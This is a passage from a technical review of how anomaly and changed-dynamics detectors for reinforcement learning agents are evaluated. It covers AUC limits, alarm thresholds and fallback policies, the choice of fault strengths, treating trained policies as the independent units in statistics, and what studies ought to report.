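On house numbers, ODIN missed half of the unfamiliar pictures despite a high AUC of 0.899. For this dataset, the AUC and the AUTC both correctly rank SNGP above ODIN. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUTC still ranks SNGP higher, although SNGP missed more than three times as many pictures as ODIN at the same false-alarm rate. The AUC ranks the two detectors correctly in both cases, so the AUTC is not a reliable replacement for it.

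Their advice about thresholds is more useful than the new metric. They recommend using the same threshold for all OOD data and choosing it from clean data or from separate OOD examples, never from the OOD data in the final test. For an agent, a detector should therefore use one threshold for weak motors, altered gravity and extra mass. The false-positive rate at 95% detection does not meet this standard, because it allows a different threshold for each fault.

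### Time to act and a safe fallback

An alarm is useful only if a person or program can respond to it in time. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of failure warnings for a robot-control model, says a deployment test should measure false alarms, misses and usable lead time, with thresholds set on separate clean data. The study measured only how well its scores ranked past runs. It also cautions that repeating an action or aborting does not recover the task. Haider and colleagues similarly note that PEDM still needs a fallback policy, such as handing control to a person.

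Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a detector and a fallback together. The agent, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality of a streamed video as the network speed changes. The fallback is Buffer-Based, a simple, widely tested rule that takes over from Pensieve when the detector flags the situation as too unfamiliar.

The experiments used six collections of network speeds, two from real mobile networks and four artificial. Pensieve always did better than the simple rule when it was trained and tested on the same collection. In the 30 combinations where the training and test collections differed, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random.

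Rotman and colleagues compared three signals for switching from Pensieve to the simple rule, based on unusual network speeds, disagreement between five separately trained agents, and disagreement between five estimates of future reward. They adjusted the thresholds so all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks. On those networks, each version did better than the simple rule but slightly worse than Pensieve alone, because it sometimes switched needlessly. On unfamiliar networks, all three improved on Pensieve's average, median and worst results. The version based on unusual network speeds had the best average and worst-case results. The version based on disagreement between agents still did worse on average than random choice.

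This test is closer to what an operator needs than an AUC, because it measures the performance of the whole system, including the effect of false alarms. The result may not hold for robots, though, because a bad decision in video streaming causes only a pause or a blurred picture, and the system can correct it a few seconds later.

The version based on network speeds waited for three flagged steps in a row, so that one odd reading would not make it switch. If a detector flags 5% of clean steps independently, a run of three occurs in about one of every 17 clean 500-step episodes. If, at the same 5% rate, each flagged step has a 50% chance of being followed by another, such runs occur about three times per episode. Waiting for three flagged steps helps much less when false alarms cluster, and it adds at least two steps to the delay.

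A fallback for a robot must also work under the changed physics. If a lander's engine control is stuck, switching to a second policy that uses the same engine control won't help. The alarm must come early enough for the fallback to succeed. At 50 steps per second, a delay of 12.5 steps is a quarter of a second, and 297 steps is about six seconds. Either could be acceptable for a slow loss of motor strength, but a walking robot may fall in well under six seconds.

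In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) built this time limit into the monitor. It estimates whether a particular balancing policy could still bring a humanoid robot to a stable, upright stop within three seconds, not whether the physics has changed. If the estimated risk or the monitor's uncertainty becomes too high, the balancing policy takes over. The researchers set the risk threshold well below the level at which recovery becomes doubtful, so that the switch happens early enough.

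A humanoid with a heavier load might not trigger this monitor if the balancing policy can cope with the extra weight. A hard push could trigger it even though the physics is the same as in training. The first case is a miss and the second is a false alarm if the aim is to detect changed dynamics, but both responses are correct if the aim is to prevent a fall.

Feng and colleagues trained the monitor in simulation, with random variation in friction, body mass and motor response, and then ran it on a real robot. Its estimates depend on how the balancing policy behaved in simulation. If a motor failed in a way the simulation did not include, the monitor could overestimate the chance of recovery. A detector of changed dynamics could be a useful second check here, because it compares what the robot does with what the original physics predicts.

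## Does a low AUC mean the detector has failed?

People often take an AUC near 0.5 as the mark of a poor detector. But the AUC also depends on the fault, on the data that the detector receives and on how the researchers label the steps. A low value can have any of four causes:

- The fault barely changes the physics.
- The fault changes the physics, but the data that the detector scores contain little trace of it.
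- The data contain a clear trace, but the detector does not respond to it.
- The researchers label steps "OOD" on which the fault has no effect.

A detector has failed only if it misses a clear trace of the changed dynamics. AUCs far below 0.5 usually occur instead because the scores drift during an episode.

### The highest AUC the data allow

A detector may score a single observation, a transition or a window of several steps. The earlier limit on detectors of single observations applies to all of these:

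AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − D)²/2 = ½ + D − D²/2

Here D is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and faulty data, which we called δ before but now measure on whatever data the detector scores. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The ROC curve cannot cross the limiting line, and the subtracted term is the area of the triangle above that line.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use this ceiling in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* to study whether a detector can tell machine-written text from human writing. They point out that the ceiling rises when a detector scores several samples together. A detector given a longer window can ignore the extra steps, so D cannot be smaller for the longer window. Extra steps usually increase D, though by less when the steps are correlated.

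The table shows the effect for independent Gaussian readings that a fault raises by half a standard deviation:

| Steps scored together | D | Ceiling | Best achievable AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A detector that uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without the fault, achieves the best possible AUC. That AUC is usually somewhat below the ceiling, because the detector's ROC curve is only guaranteed to touch the limiting line at one threshold, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that this detector reaches the ceiling.

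The machine with the half-strength motor shows how the data and the detector can each lower the AUC. A single deviation from the target has D = 0, so no detector using it alone can have an AUC above 0.5. A pair of successive deviations has D = 0.22, which limits the AUC to at most 0.69. The best detector multiplies the two deviations, because they tend to have opposite signs when the motor is healthy and the same sign when it is at half strength. Its AUC is 0.67. The squared error of a perfect forward model has an AUC of only 0.56 because it doesn't use all the evidence in the pair.

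But the multiplying detector works only because its designer knows which fault to expect. If the motor became a quarter stronger instead, successive deviations would have opposite signs even more consistently, so the faulty steps would score lower than the clean ones. The squared error would rise in both cases. A detector fitted only to clean data may have to give up some AUC on each fault to respond to many.

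Researchers rarely know D for a real task, but a successful detector puts a lower limit on it. By the formula, an AUC of 0.90 requires a D of at least 0.55. Low AUCs don't prove that D is small, because another detector might find a trace that all the tested ones missed.

### Very small changes

The 1% faults in Haider and colleagues' study are the clearest case of a change too small to detect from one step. PEDM's AUCs for these faults were 0.47 to 0.58, close to guessing, but the policy's average reward changed by at most 1%. Haider and colleagues therefore consider missing such faults acceptable in most circumstances.

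One of the faults multiplies the mass of every body part. In the earlier single-push CartPole example, adding 1% to the masses of the cart and pole reduces the cart's new velocity from 0.1951 to 0.1932. If a forward model's velocity errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the fault shifts the error by about a fifth of a standard deviation. On this reading, a detector that tests for a shift in the right direction would have an AUC of 0.55, and one that squares the error would have an AUC of 0.51.

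A detector with a low AUC on single steps can still detect such a fault by averaging errors over many steps. If the same shift occurred in 100 independent errors, averaging them would give an AUC of 0.91. This would take 100 steps, and the detector would have to know the direction of the shift.

Increasing the strength of a fault can show whether a detector responds to it at all. In their benchmark paper, Mittag and colleagues multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant and tested PEDM at five strengths. The last column below translates each AUC into the shift, in standard deviations, that would produce it under the simple Gaussian model:

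| Severity | Multiplier | AUC | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 2.1 |

The AUC rises steadily with the multiplier, and doubling the extra movement from 15% to 30% doubles the equivalent shift. PEDM therefore responds to this fault, and its AUC of 0.608 at the lowest severity reflects a weak signal. A better detector might still have extracted more signal from the same data.

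The irreversibility study gives some evidence that better detectors achieve higher AUCs on weak faults. Mittag and colleagues averaged results over six environments and four faults, three of them sensor faults. At the weakest of five fault strengths, ACTI, their calibrated detector that averages over 20 steps, had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the higher strengths, the gaps shrank to about 0.01–0.02. Weak faults lowered every detector's AUC, but they lowered some much more than others.

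The same study also shows how to check the size of a change without a detector. Before running any, Mittag and colleagues compared faulty episodes with clean ones, for example by measuring the typical difference between their states. They then chose five fault strengths that produced roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed their checks, in some cases because a higher setting produced a smaller effect.

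### Labels on unaffected steps

Suppose a fault affects only a share f of the steps that researchers label "OOD", and the other steps look exactly like clean ones. If A is the AUC for the affected steps alone, then

AUC = fA + (1 − f)/2

If a fault affects only a fraction f of the labelled steps, even a detector that separates every affected step perfectly has an AUC of only (1 + f)/2. When the fault affects one labelled step in five, that is 0.60.

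This may explain much of PEDM's AUC of 0.636 on the benchmark fault that scales the lander's motion only when the agent fires the main engine. A perfect detector of single transitions would have the same AUC if the main engine fired on 27% of the steps after onset. Computing the AUC on those steps alone would show whether PEDM detects the fault when the fault affects the motion.

The labels also lower the AUC for the benchmark's gradual fault. PEDM's AUC was 0.869 for this fault, compared with 0.927 for the constant multiplier. The results at different strengths can account for this gap. Suppose the multiplier rises steadily from 1 to 2.2 over 200 steps, then stays there for the remaining 134. If each step is as detectable as the table above suggests for its multiplier, the AUC should be about 0.84. The estimate is rough, but it gives no reason to think PEDM has special difficulty with gradual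 faults.

### Action-specific faults and delayed readings

When several detectors face the same fault, their results can help to separate a missing trace from a detector that ignores one. In the irreversibility study, Mittag and colleagues tested a fault that shrinks the change in state by up to 80%, but only after a particular action. They also tested readings that arrive up to ten steps late. These are the AUCs, averaged over five fault strengths:

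| Fault and task | PEDM | ACTI | ACTI without actions | Best of 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-specific, Breakout | 0.600 | 0.894 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| Action-specific, Acrobot | 0.622 | 0.630 | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| Delay, LunarLander | 0.733 | about 0.68 | 0.517 | 0.733 |
| Delay, Breakout | 0.540 | 0.680 | 0.662 | 0.720 |

On Breakout, ACTI's result shows that the action-specific fault left a clear trace, which PEDM mostly missed. One possible reason is that PEDM scores one transition at a time. The researchers included this fault only where the triggering action made up 20% to 80% of clean steps. If the share was near 20%, even a perfect detector of single transitions would have an AUC of only about 0.60, because the labels also count unaffected steps as changed. ACTI's 20-step average can stay high between affected steps. Another possible reason is that ACTI responds to unusually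 small prediction errors as well as large ones, and shrinking the changes in state could produce both.

Mittag and colleagues designed the action-specific fault to test directly whether actions help a detector. On Breakout, actions did not help, since the version of ACTI without them did just as well. The Breakout result is also weaker evidence about physics than the fault's name suggests, because the researchers fed the altered changes back through the agent's observations there instead of changing the game's full state.

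On Acrobot, no detector had an AUC above 0.645, and the cause is unclear. The labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the affected steps had been easy to recognise and spread through the episode, ACTI's averaging should have raised its AUC well above PEDM's. The fault may leave only a faint trace in the transitions, or all 15 detectors may have missed a clearer one. PEDM had an AUC of 0.948 on Acrobot with a different fault, but that fault enlarges the change in state at every step, by up to 150%. A classifier trained on labelled clean and faulty transitions could help identify the cause. A high AUC on new episodes would prove that the trace exists, while a low AUC would make a faint trace more likely, without proving it.

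Delayed readings on LunarLander are hard to detect without the actions. Once the delay has begun, each late reading follows the previous one just as it did in the original flight, so a detector that receives only the states has almost nothing to find. ACTI's AUC without actions was 0.517. But the log still records each action on time, so it pairs the current command with movement from several steps earlier. PEDM and ACTI can detect this mismatch only when the command has changed during the delay, which may explain why even PEDM reached only 0.733. Including actions raises AUC by just 0.010 on average, but by about 0.16 on this fault.

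On Breakout, the version of ACTI without actions reached an AUC of 0.662 for delayed readings, so the states alone contained some evidence of the delay. DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER that keeps a running total, did best at 0.720. PEDM's score of 0.540 is therefore at least partly a shortcoming of PEDM. We don't know whether any detector could do much better than DEXTER+C.

Mittag and colleagues excluded delayed readings from the other four environments because longer delays sometimes had smaller effects. For the running robots, a likely reason is that a gait repeats, so a reading delayed by one full stride shows nearly the same posture as a current one.

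### Should the label mark a change or a failure?

In the severe CartPole tests by Haider and colleagues, PEDM had an AUC of 0.96, although the policy lost only 2% of its reward. This is an excellent result for detecting changed physics, but most of PEDM's alarms are false if the aim is to warn that the policy is failing.

For image classifiers, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* for labelling failures instead of changes. They object that many detectors are presented as ways to catch a classifier's mistakes but are tested on whether they recognise images from a different source, even though a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. The researchers recommend measuring the error rate among the predictions that a detector lets through, averaged over all thresholds. When they compared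 methods from several fields on this measure, the classifier's own confidence in its top answer, a simple baseline, did best overall.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They simulated one for two networks and 27 sets of OOD images, using the true labels to reject every OOD image and accept every familiar one. When the OOD images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the images were brighter, blurred or deliberately misleading, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers. For example, one classifier correctly identified about 94% of the original images and still identified about 80% after a change in brightness.

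A detector can therefore have an AUC of 1 for detecting OOD images and still miss the model's errors and reject images the model would have handled correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, repeats the argument that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

Applying the same idea to agents is harder. A classifier's answer is immediately right or wrong, but there is no correct answer for a single push on a cart, and the consequences may take many steps to appear. Researchers would have to define failure, for example as a fall within the next 50 steps or a large drop in the episode's reward. The failure labels would also depend on the policy, so retraining it could change them even if the faults stayed the same.

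Even so, the effect on reward is worth reporting, because the AUC is a poor guide to it. When Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on sensor drift, they found:

| Task | Change in reward | PEDM AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | +1% | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | −1% | 0.65 |
| Walker | −1% | 0.63 |
| Hopper | −2% | 0.77 |
| Ant | −4% | 0.87 |
| CartPole | −6% | 0.57 |
| LunarLander | −13% | 0.74 |

Haider and colleagues suggest that PEDM did badly on sensor drift because drift disturbs the policy less than the other sensor faults do. That may explain the low averages, but not the differences between tasks. PEDM detected drift perfectly on Acrobot, where drift did no harm, and did worst on CartPole, where drift reduced the reward by 6%.

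The main argument for labelling changes is that a harmless change can be an early sign of a harmful one. For example, when the machine with the weakening motor is at three quarters of its normal strength, it stays slightly closer to its target than at full strength. At half strength, it performs exactly as well as at full strength. At a quarter, the variance of its deviations is 1.6 times the full-strength value, and at a tenth it is 3.6 times. A performance monitor would give no warning until the motor had lost more than half its strength, but a detector of changed physics could raise the alarm while the machine was still working normally.

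A result from Haider and colleagues partly supports this argument. They pushed on the Reacher arm with different forces, and PEDM detected the push very well even when the reward had fallen only slightly. But each force was constant within its episode, so the test did not follow a single fault as it grew worse. A more direct test would strengthen a fault until the agent failed and measure how far in advance the alarm sounded. It would also need harmless changes that never get worse, because alarms on those would count as false warnings.

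The better label depends on what the operator will do after an alarm. If the operator will inspect a motor at the next service, a change in the physics is the right target, even if the robot still works well. If the operator will stop the robot at once, predicting failure matters more, and frequent alarms for harmless changes could do more harm than good.

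## Does an AUC carry over to other faults, policies and environments?

An AUC applies to the faults, policies and environments the researchers tested. Many published figures are averages over all three, and an average can be far from the AUC for the fault an operator cares about.

### What an average over nine faults hides

When Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander in July 2026, PEDM, the ensemble of forward models, had the highest average AUC, at 0.874. The average gives equal weight to nine faults, and the best detector changed from fault to fault:

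| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Recording | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Delayed observations | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine control | Flight | Kernel density | 0.919 |
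| Scaled dynamics | Flight | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Scaling on main-engine steps only | Flight | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | Flight | PEDM | 0.869 |

PEDM's average AUC over all nine faults is 0.874. It came first on only four of them, and its average on those four is 0.782, so its average on the other five must have been 0.947. Its high overall average therefore comes mainly from faults that another detector caught even better. For an operator who wants to detect changed physics, PEDM's average of 0.811 on the three faults that scale the lander's motion is a better guide than the overall average.

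The choice of faults also affects the gap between detectors. The detector that uses time-series features averaged 0.839 overall, 0.035 below PEDM. On the three scaling faults it averaged 0.729, and the gap was 0.082. Kernel density estimation was the best detector for two faults but averaged about 0.66 on the other seven.

Mittag and colleagues conclude that any single detector will detect some kinds of fault poorly. An operator could run two detectors side by side, but if each flags 5% of clean steps, the pair will flag between 5% and 10%.

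### The four faults behind an AUC of 0.958

ACTI's average AUC of 0.958 in the November 2026 study covers three sensor faults and a stuck motor, none of which changes gravity, mass or friction. From the average alone, ACTI's AUC for the stuck motor could be anywhere from 0.832 to 1. It would be 0.832 if the AUC for each of the other three faults were 1.

Mittag and colleagues used these four faults because only these passed the study's checks on fault strength in all six environments. The checks involved no detector and required five clearly different strengths, an effect that did not shrink at higher settings, and a numerically stable simulation. The researchers had first required at least six faults per environment, but lowered the minimum to four after the screening showed that six was not achievable. They made this change before running any detector.

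This rule makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it removed the faults closest to a change in physics. It excluded scaled dynamics and gradual drift in the three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, because the simulations became unstable at high strengths. This probably happened because both faults multiply every change in the state by up to 2.5, which could push a robot's foot below the ground and produce enormous contact forces. ACTI's highest AUCs, between 0.982 and 0.988, come from these three environments, where the stuck motor was the only fault that changed how the robot responded to commands.

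Both faults passed in the other three environments, and Mittag and colleagues report those results separately. The table compares them with the four headline faults in the same environments. It uses the version of ACTI without actions, whose overall average was only 0.010 lower than that of the full version:

| Environment | Detector | Headline faults | Scaled dynamics | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
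| LunarLander | ACTI without actions | 0.933 | 0.803 | 0.720 |
| LunarLander | PEDM | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.729 |
| Acrobot | ACTI without actions | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.879 |
| Acrobot | PEDM | 0.904 | 0.948 | 0.894 |
| Breakout | ACTI without actions | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.809 |
| Breakout | PEDM | 0.805 | 0.727 | 0.667 |

On LunarLander, both detectors did much worse on the dynamics faults than on the headline faults. On Acrobot, scaled dynamics was no harder to detect than the headline faults, so a fault that is hard to detect in one environment may be easy in another. Averaged over the three environments and both dynamics faults, the AUC was 0.84 for ACTI without actions and 0.79 for PEDM, compared with 0.93 and 0.86 for the headline faults. ACTI's lead over PEDM was slightly smaller on the dynamics faults and came mostly from Breakout.

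Scaled dynamics only roughly approximates a physical change. If gravity doubles, a falling lander gains speed faster, but its position still changes by its velocity times the length of the time step. Multiplying every change in the state by 2.2 breaks that relation, because the lander moves 2.2 times as far as its velocity implies. A forward model can detect this mismatch directly. Altered gravity or mass doesn't create this mismatch, so it may be harder to detect than these AUCs suggest.

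### Fixing the strength of a fault in advance

In the July benchmark, PEDM's AUC for scaled dynamics ranged from 0.608 to 0.927, depending only on the strength of the fault. A researcher who sees the detectors' results before choosing the fault strength can therefore pick one that gives a high or low AUC. The choice can also favor one detector, since ACTI's lead over PEDM in the November study was much larger for weak faults than for strong ones.

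This can happen without any intent to mislead. Suppose a new detector and an old one are equally good, and random error in the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.02 at each of five strengths. A researcher who reports only the strength at which the new detector looks best will, on average, report a lead of about 0.023.

Earlier studies chose fault strengths by their effect on the policy. Danesh and Fern used pilot runs to avoid faults that made the agent fail at once. Haider and colleagues chose strengths separately for each environment, so that the faults visibly affected the policy without ruining it. Both rules are reasonable because neither depends on a detector's score. But Haider and colleagues also wanted faults that were not trivial to detect, and it is unclear how they judged this. They describe their "minor" and "severe" settings as somewhat arbitrary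 points on a continuous scale.

Strengths chosen this way differ widely between studies. Danesh and Fern's robot tasks raise gravity from 9.8 to at most 10.5, while the tests by Prashant and colleagues use any value from 0.1 to 50. Two AUCs for "altered gravity" may therefore measure the detection of very different changes.

Mittag and colleagues chose five strengths for each fault by measuring its effect on a pilot policy, for example as the typical difference between faulty and clean states. Each strength is a share of the largest effect they could achieve for that fault in that environment. The third strength for sensor noise is therefore not physically equivalent to the third strength for a stuck motor. Other policies may also respond to a fault more or less strongly than the pilot policy did.

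### Why policies are the independent units

All the episodes of one policy reflect the same learned behaviour. One trained lander may descend quickly and brake late, while another hovers, and a detector fitted to the first lander's flights learns what is normal for that policy. Running more episodes gives a more precise AUC for that policy but no information about others, so Mittag and colleagues treated each trained policy as one observation in the November study. For each policy, they recorded new clean episodes, refitted the detectors and reset the thresholds.

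If the AUC varies between policies with standard deviation σ_p, and between episodes of the same policy with standard deviation σ_e, the standard error of an average over P policies with E episodes each is

√(σ_p² / P + σ_e² / (P × E))

Extra episodes shrink only the second term. With σ_p = 0.03 and σ_e = 0.10, for example:

| Policies | Episodes per policy | True standard error | Standard error if episodes count as independent |
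|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

The researcher would report an error ten times too small after running 1,000 episodes of one policy. Running 20 episodes of each of ten policies gives a much better estimate with a fifth as many episodes.

The July benchmark used one policy in one environment. Mittag and colleagues computed its confidence intervals by resampling episodes, so the intervals apply only to that policy. In November they trained ten policies in each of six environments, kept all of them regardless of performance, and resampled policies instead of episodes.

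The November intervals give a rough idea of how much the AUC varies between policies. For scaled dynamics on LunarLander, PEDM's average AUC was 0.790, with a 95% interval from 0.764 to 0.821. With ten policies, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 between policies, so a study that used only one of them could easily have reported 0.74 or 0.84. The AUC depends on the policy far more for some detectors than for others. For the headline faults on HalfCheetah, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 for kernel density estimation and 0.006 for PEDM. This is partly because PEDM's AUC was close to 1 and had little room to vary. Kernel density estimation also scores the robot's postures, which depend on the gait each policy has learned.

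One result did carry over from July to November. PEDM's AUC for scaled dynamics on LunarLander, averaged over five fault strengths, was 0.791 with the July policy and 0.790 with the ten new policies. The two sets of strengths differed, so the close match is partly luck. But the match suggests that PEDM's much higher July figure of 0.927 was due to a strong fault and not to an unusually favourable policy.

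The interval for ACTI's headline AUC, 0.953 to 0.963, covers new policies trained the same way, in the same environments and with the same four faults. It does not cover new environments, and ACTI's AUC ranged from 0.909 on Breakout to 0.988 on Humanoid. Treating the six environments as a random sample would widen the interval for the average AUC nearly sevenfold, to about 0.92 to 0.99. Even this interval is optimistic, because researchers choose environments for convenience, not at random.

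When two detectors monitor the same policies, researchers can compare them policy by policy, which cancels much of the variation between policies. Mittag and colleagues did this for ACTI and PEDM, and chose the comparison in advance. ACTI's average lead was 0.041, with an interval of only 0.037 to 0.044. The ranking of the two detectors on these faults is therefore more certain than the AUC either would reach in a new environment.

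### A result that another team could not reproduce

Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of Danesh and Fern's quantile networks, so they copied the published averages, which range from 0.91 to 0.95 over seven tasks.

Those averages match the ones in the first version of Danesh and Fern's paper, which tested only sensor faults. The later version added dynamics faults, so Haider and colleagues' statement that the benchmark contains only observation noise is true only of the first. The averages also differ between versions, so a cited average is ambiguous unless the version is specified. On Acrobot, the quantile networks' average AUC fell from 0.951 in the first version to 0.890 in the later one, probably because the later average includes the harder dynamics faults. The sensor tests seem to have changed as well, because Ant's average for sensor faults alone rose from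 0.944 to 1.00.

Another difficulty is that the same faults can affect two policies differently, as the rewards that Haider and colleagues list beside the AUCs show. On LunarLander, the two teams' policies earned similar rewards without faults, 214 and 222. Under the sensor faults, the original policy's average reward fell by 35% and the new policy's by 74%. Even an exact copy of the detector would therefore have been tested under different conditions, although the faults had the same names and came from the same benchmark.

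Because the reproduction failed, the low AUCs that Haider and colleagues measured for the quantile networks under severe action and physics faults are also weak evidence against the method. The low AUCs may result from a problem with the team's copy of the detector or its training.

### Cars, aircraft and physical robots

Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tested a detector outside the usual practice problems, in the realistic driving simulator CARLA. Their agent drives towards an obstacle and has to stop in time. Every tenth of a second, it receives the car's speed and an estimate of the distance ahead, then brakes or accelerates. A separate network estimates the distance from camera images.

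One network predicts the next state, and another predicts how large the first network's error usually is. The detector then applies a t-test, a standard check of whether an average differs from zero, to the latest T errors:

τ = D̄ / (σ̂ / √T)

Here D̄ is the average error and σ̂ is the predicted standard deviation of a single step's error. The errors keep their signs, so random errors tend to cancel, while those from a fault that always makes the car gain too much speed add up. If the fault shifts each error by 0.3 standard deviations, one step gives almost no evidence of it, but 50 independent steps give an average τ of 2.1, just above the usual cut-off of about 2.

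Gardille and Ahmad tested two changes that each sometimes made the agent hit the obstacle. The AUC was 0.82 when they raised the car's acceleration by 10% and 0.93 when they changed the weather to heavy rain at sunset. The rain acted as a sensor fault because it made the image network overestimate the distance, so only the AUC of 0.82 concerns changed dynamics.

Gardille and Ahmad considered the test reliable with more than 50 steps, which is five seconds of driving. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 70 metres in that time, so the detector could reveal a fault during ordinary driving but would be too slow during an emergency stop. The two AUCs come from one agent in one scenario. The two-page paper reports no confidence intervals, number of test episodes or window length for the AUCs, and describes the false-positive rate as low without giving a figure. We therefore can't tell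 whether 0.82 is better or worse than PEDM's 0.79 for scaled dynamics on LunarLander.

The first version of Danesh and Fern's paper included tests in an F-16 fighter simulator. The quantile networks had average AUCs of 0.91 to 0.92 when sensor faults disturbed three autopilots, one for holding airspeed, one for holding altitude and one for avoiding the ground. The autopilots followed fixed rules instead of learned policies, and the tests did not alter the aircraft's physics.

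CARLA and the F-16 model are simulators, and Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues, and Mittag and colleagues also ran their main tests in simulation. Their AUCs for changed dynamics therefore provide no direct evidence about physical robots. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out real sensor noise, worn hardware and faults that occur together. A real machine's response to commands also changes with temperature, battery charge and ordinary wear, even when nothing is wrong. These changes would spread out the scores from fault-free runs and tend to lower the AUC.

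Researchers have tested other kinds of monitor on real robots. One, by Feng and colleagues, monitors a humanoid robot's balance but does not test for changed dynamics. Haider and colleagues reviewed earlier anomaly detectors from robotics and judged several, including detectors for navigation and for a robot that helps people eat, too specialised to use on other tasks. A more general detector, which its developers had tested on a real robot arm, relied on private data and code.

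### What a study has to report

In their benchmark paper, Mittag and colleagues list the details that a valid experiment should document. They include the number of clean and faulty episodes, the onset, the detector's settings, the random seeds, the policy itself, the software versions and the method behind each confidence interval. The list omits the number of separately trained policies and the way the researchers chose the faults, both of which can change the result. For readers to compare one AUC with another, each study needs to report at least the following:

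- **Faults:** an AUC for each fault, with its strength in physical units, such as gravity raised from 9.8 to 10.5. The study should state whether the fault acted during the run or on a finished recording, and how much it changed the policy's reward.
- **Selection:** how the researchers chose the faults and strengths, whether they did so before running any detector, and which combinations they dropped.
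- **Comparison:** whether the clean scores come from earlier in the same episode or from the same time steps of a clean one, and whether the AUC pools all steps or averages over episodes.
- **Scores:** the inputs to the detector, the number of steps behind each score, and the amount of clean data used for fitting.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of policies and environments, with intervals that treat policies as the independent units.
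- **Materials:** the code, the trained policies and the exact version of the benchmark.

Two studies that report all of this may still have tested different faults on different policies. The most reliable way to compare two detectors is to fit them on the same clean data and run them on the same recorded episodes. Public test sets make this easier, but designers can tune new detectors to the faults in them. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend testing on kinds of fault that the designers did not have when building the detector.
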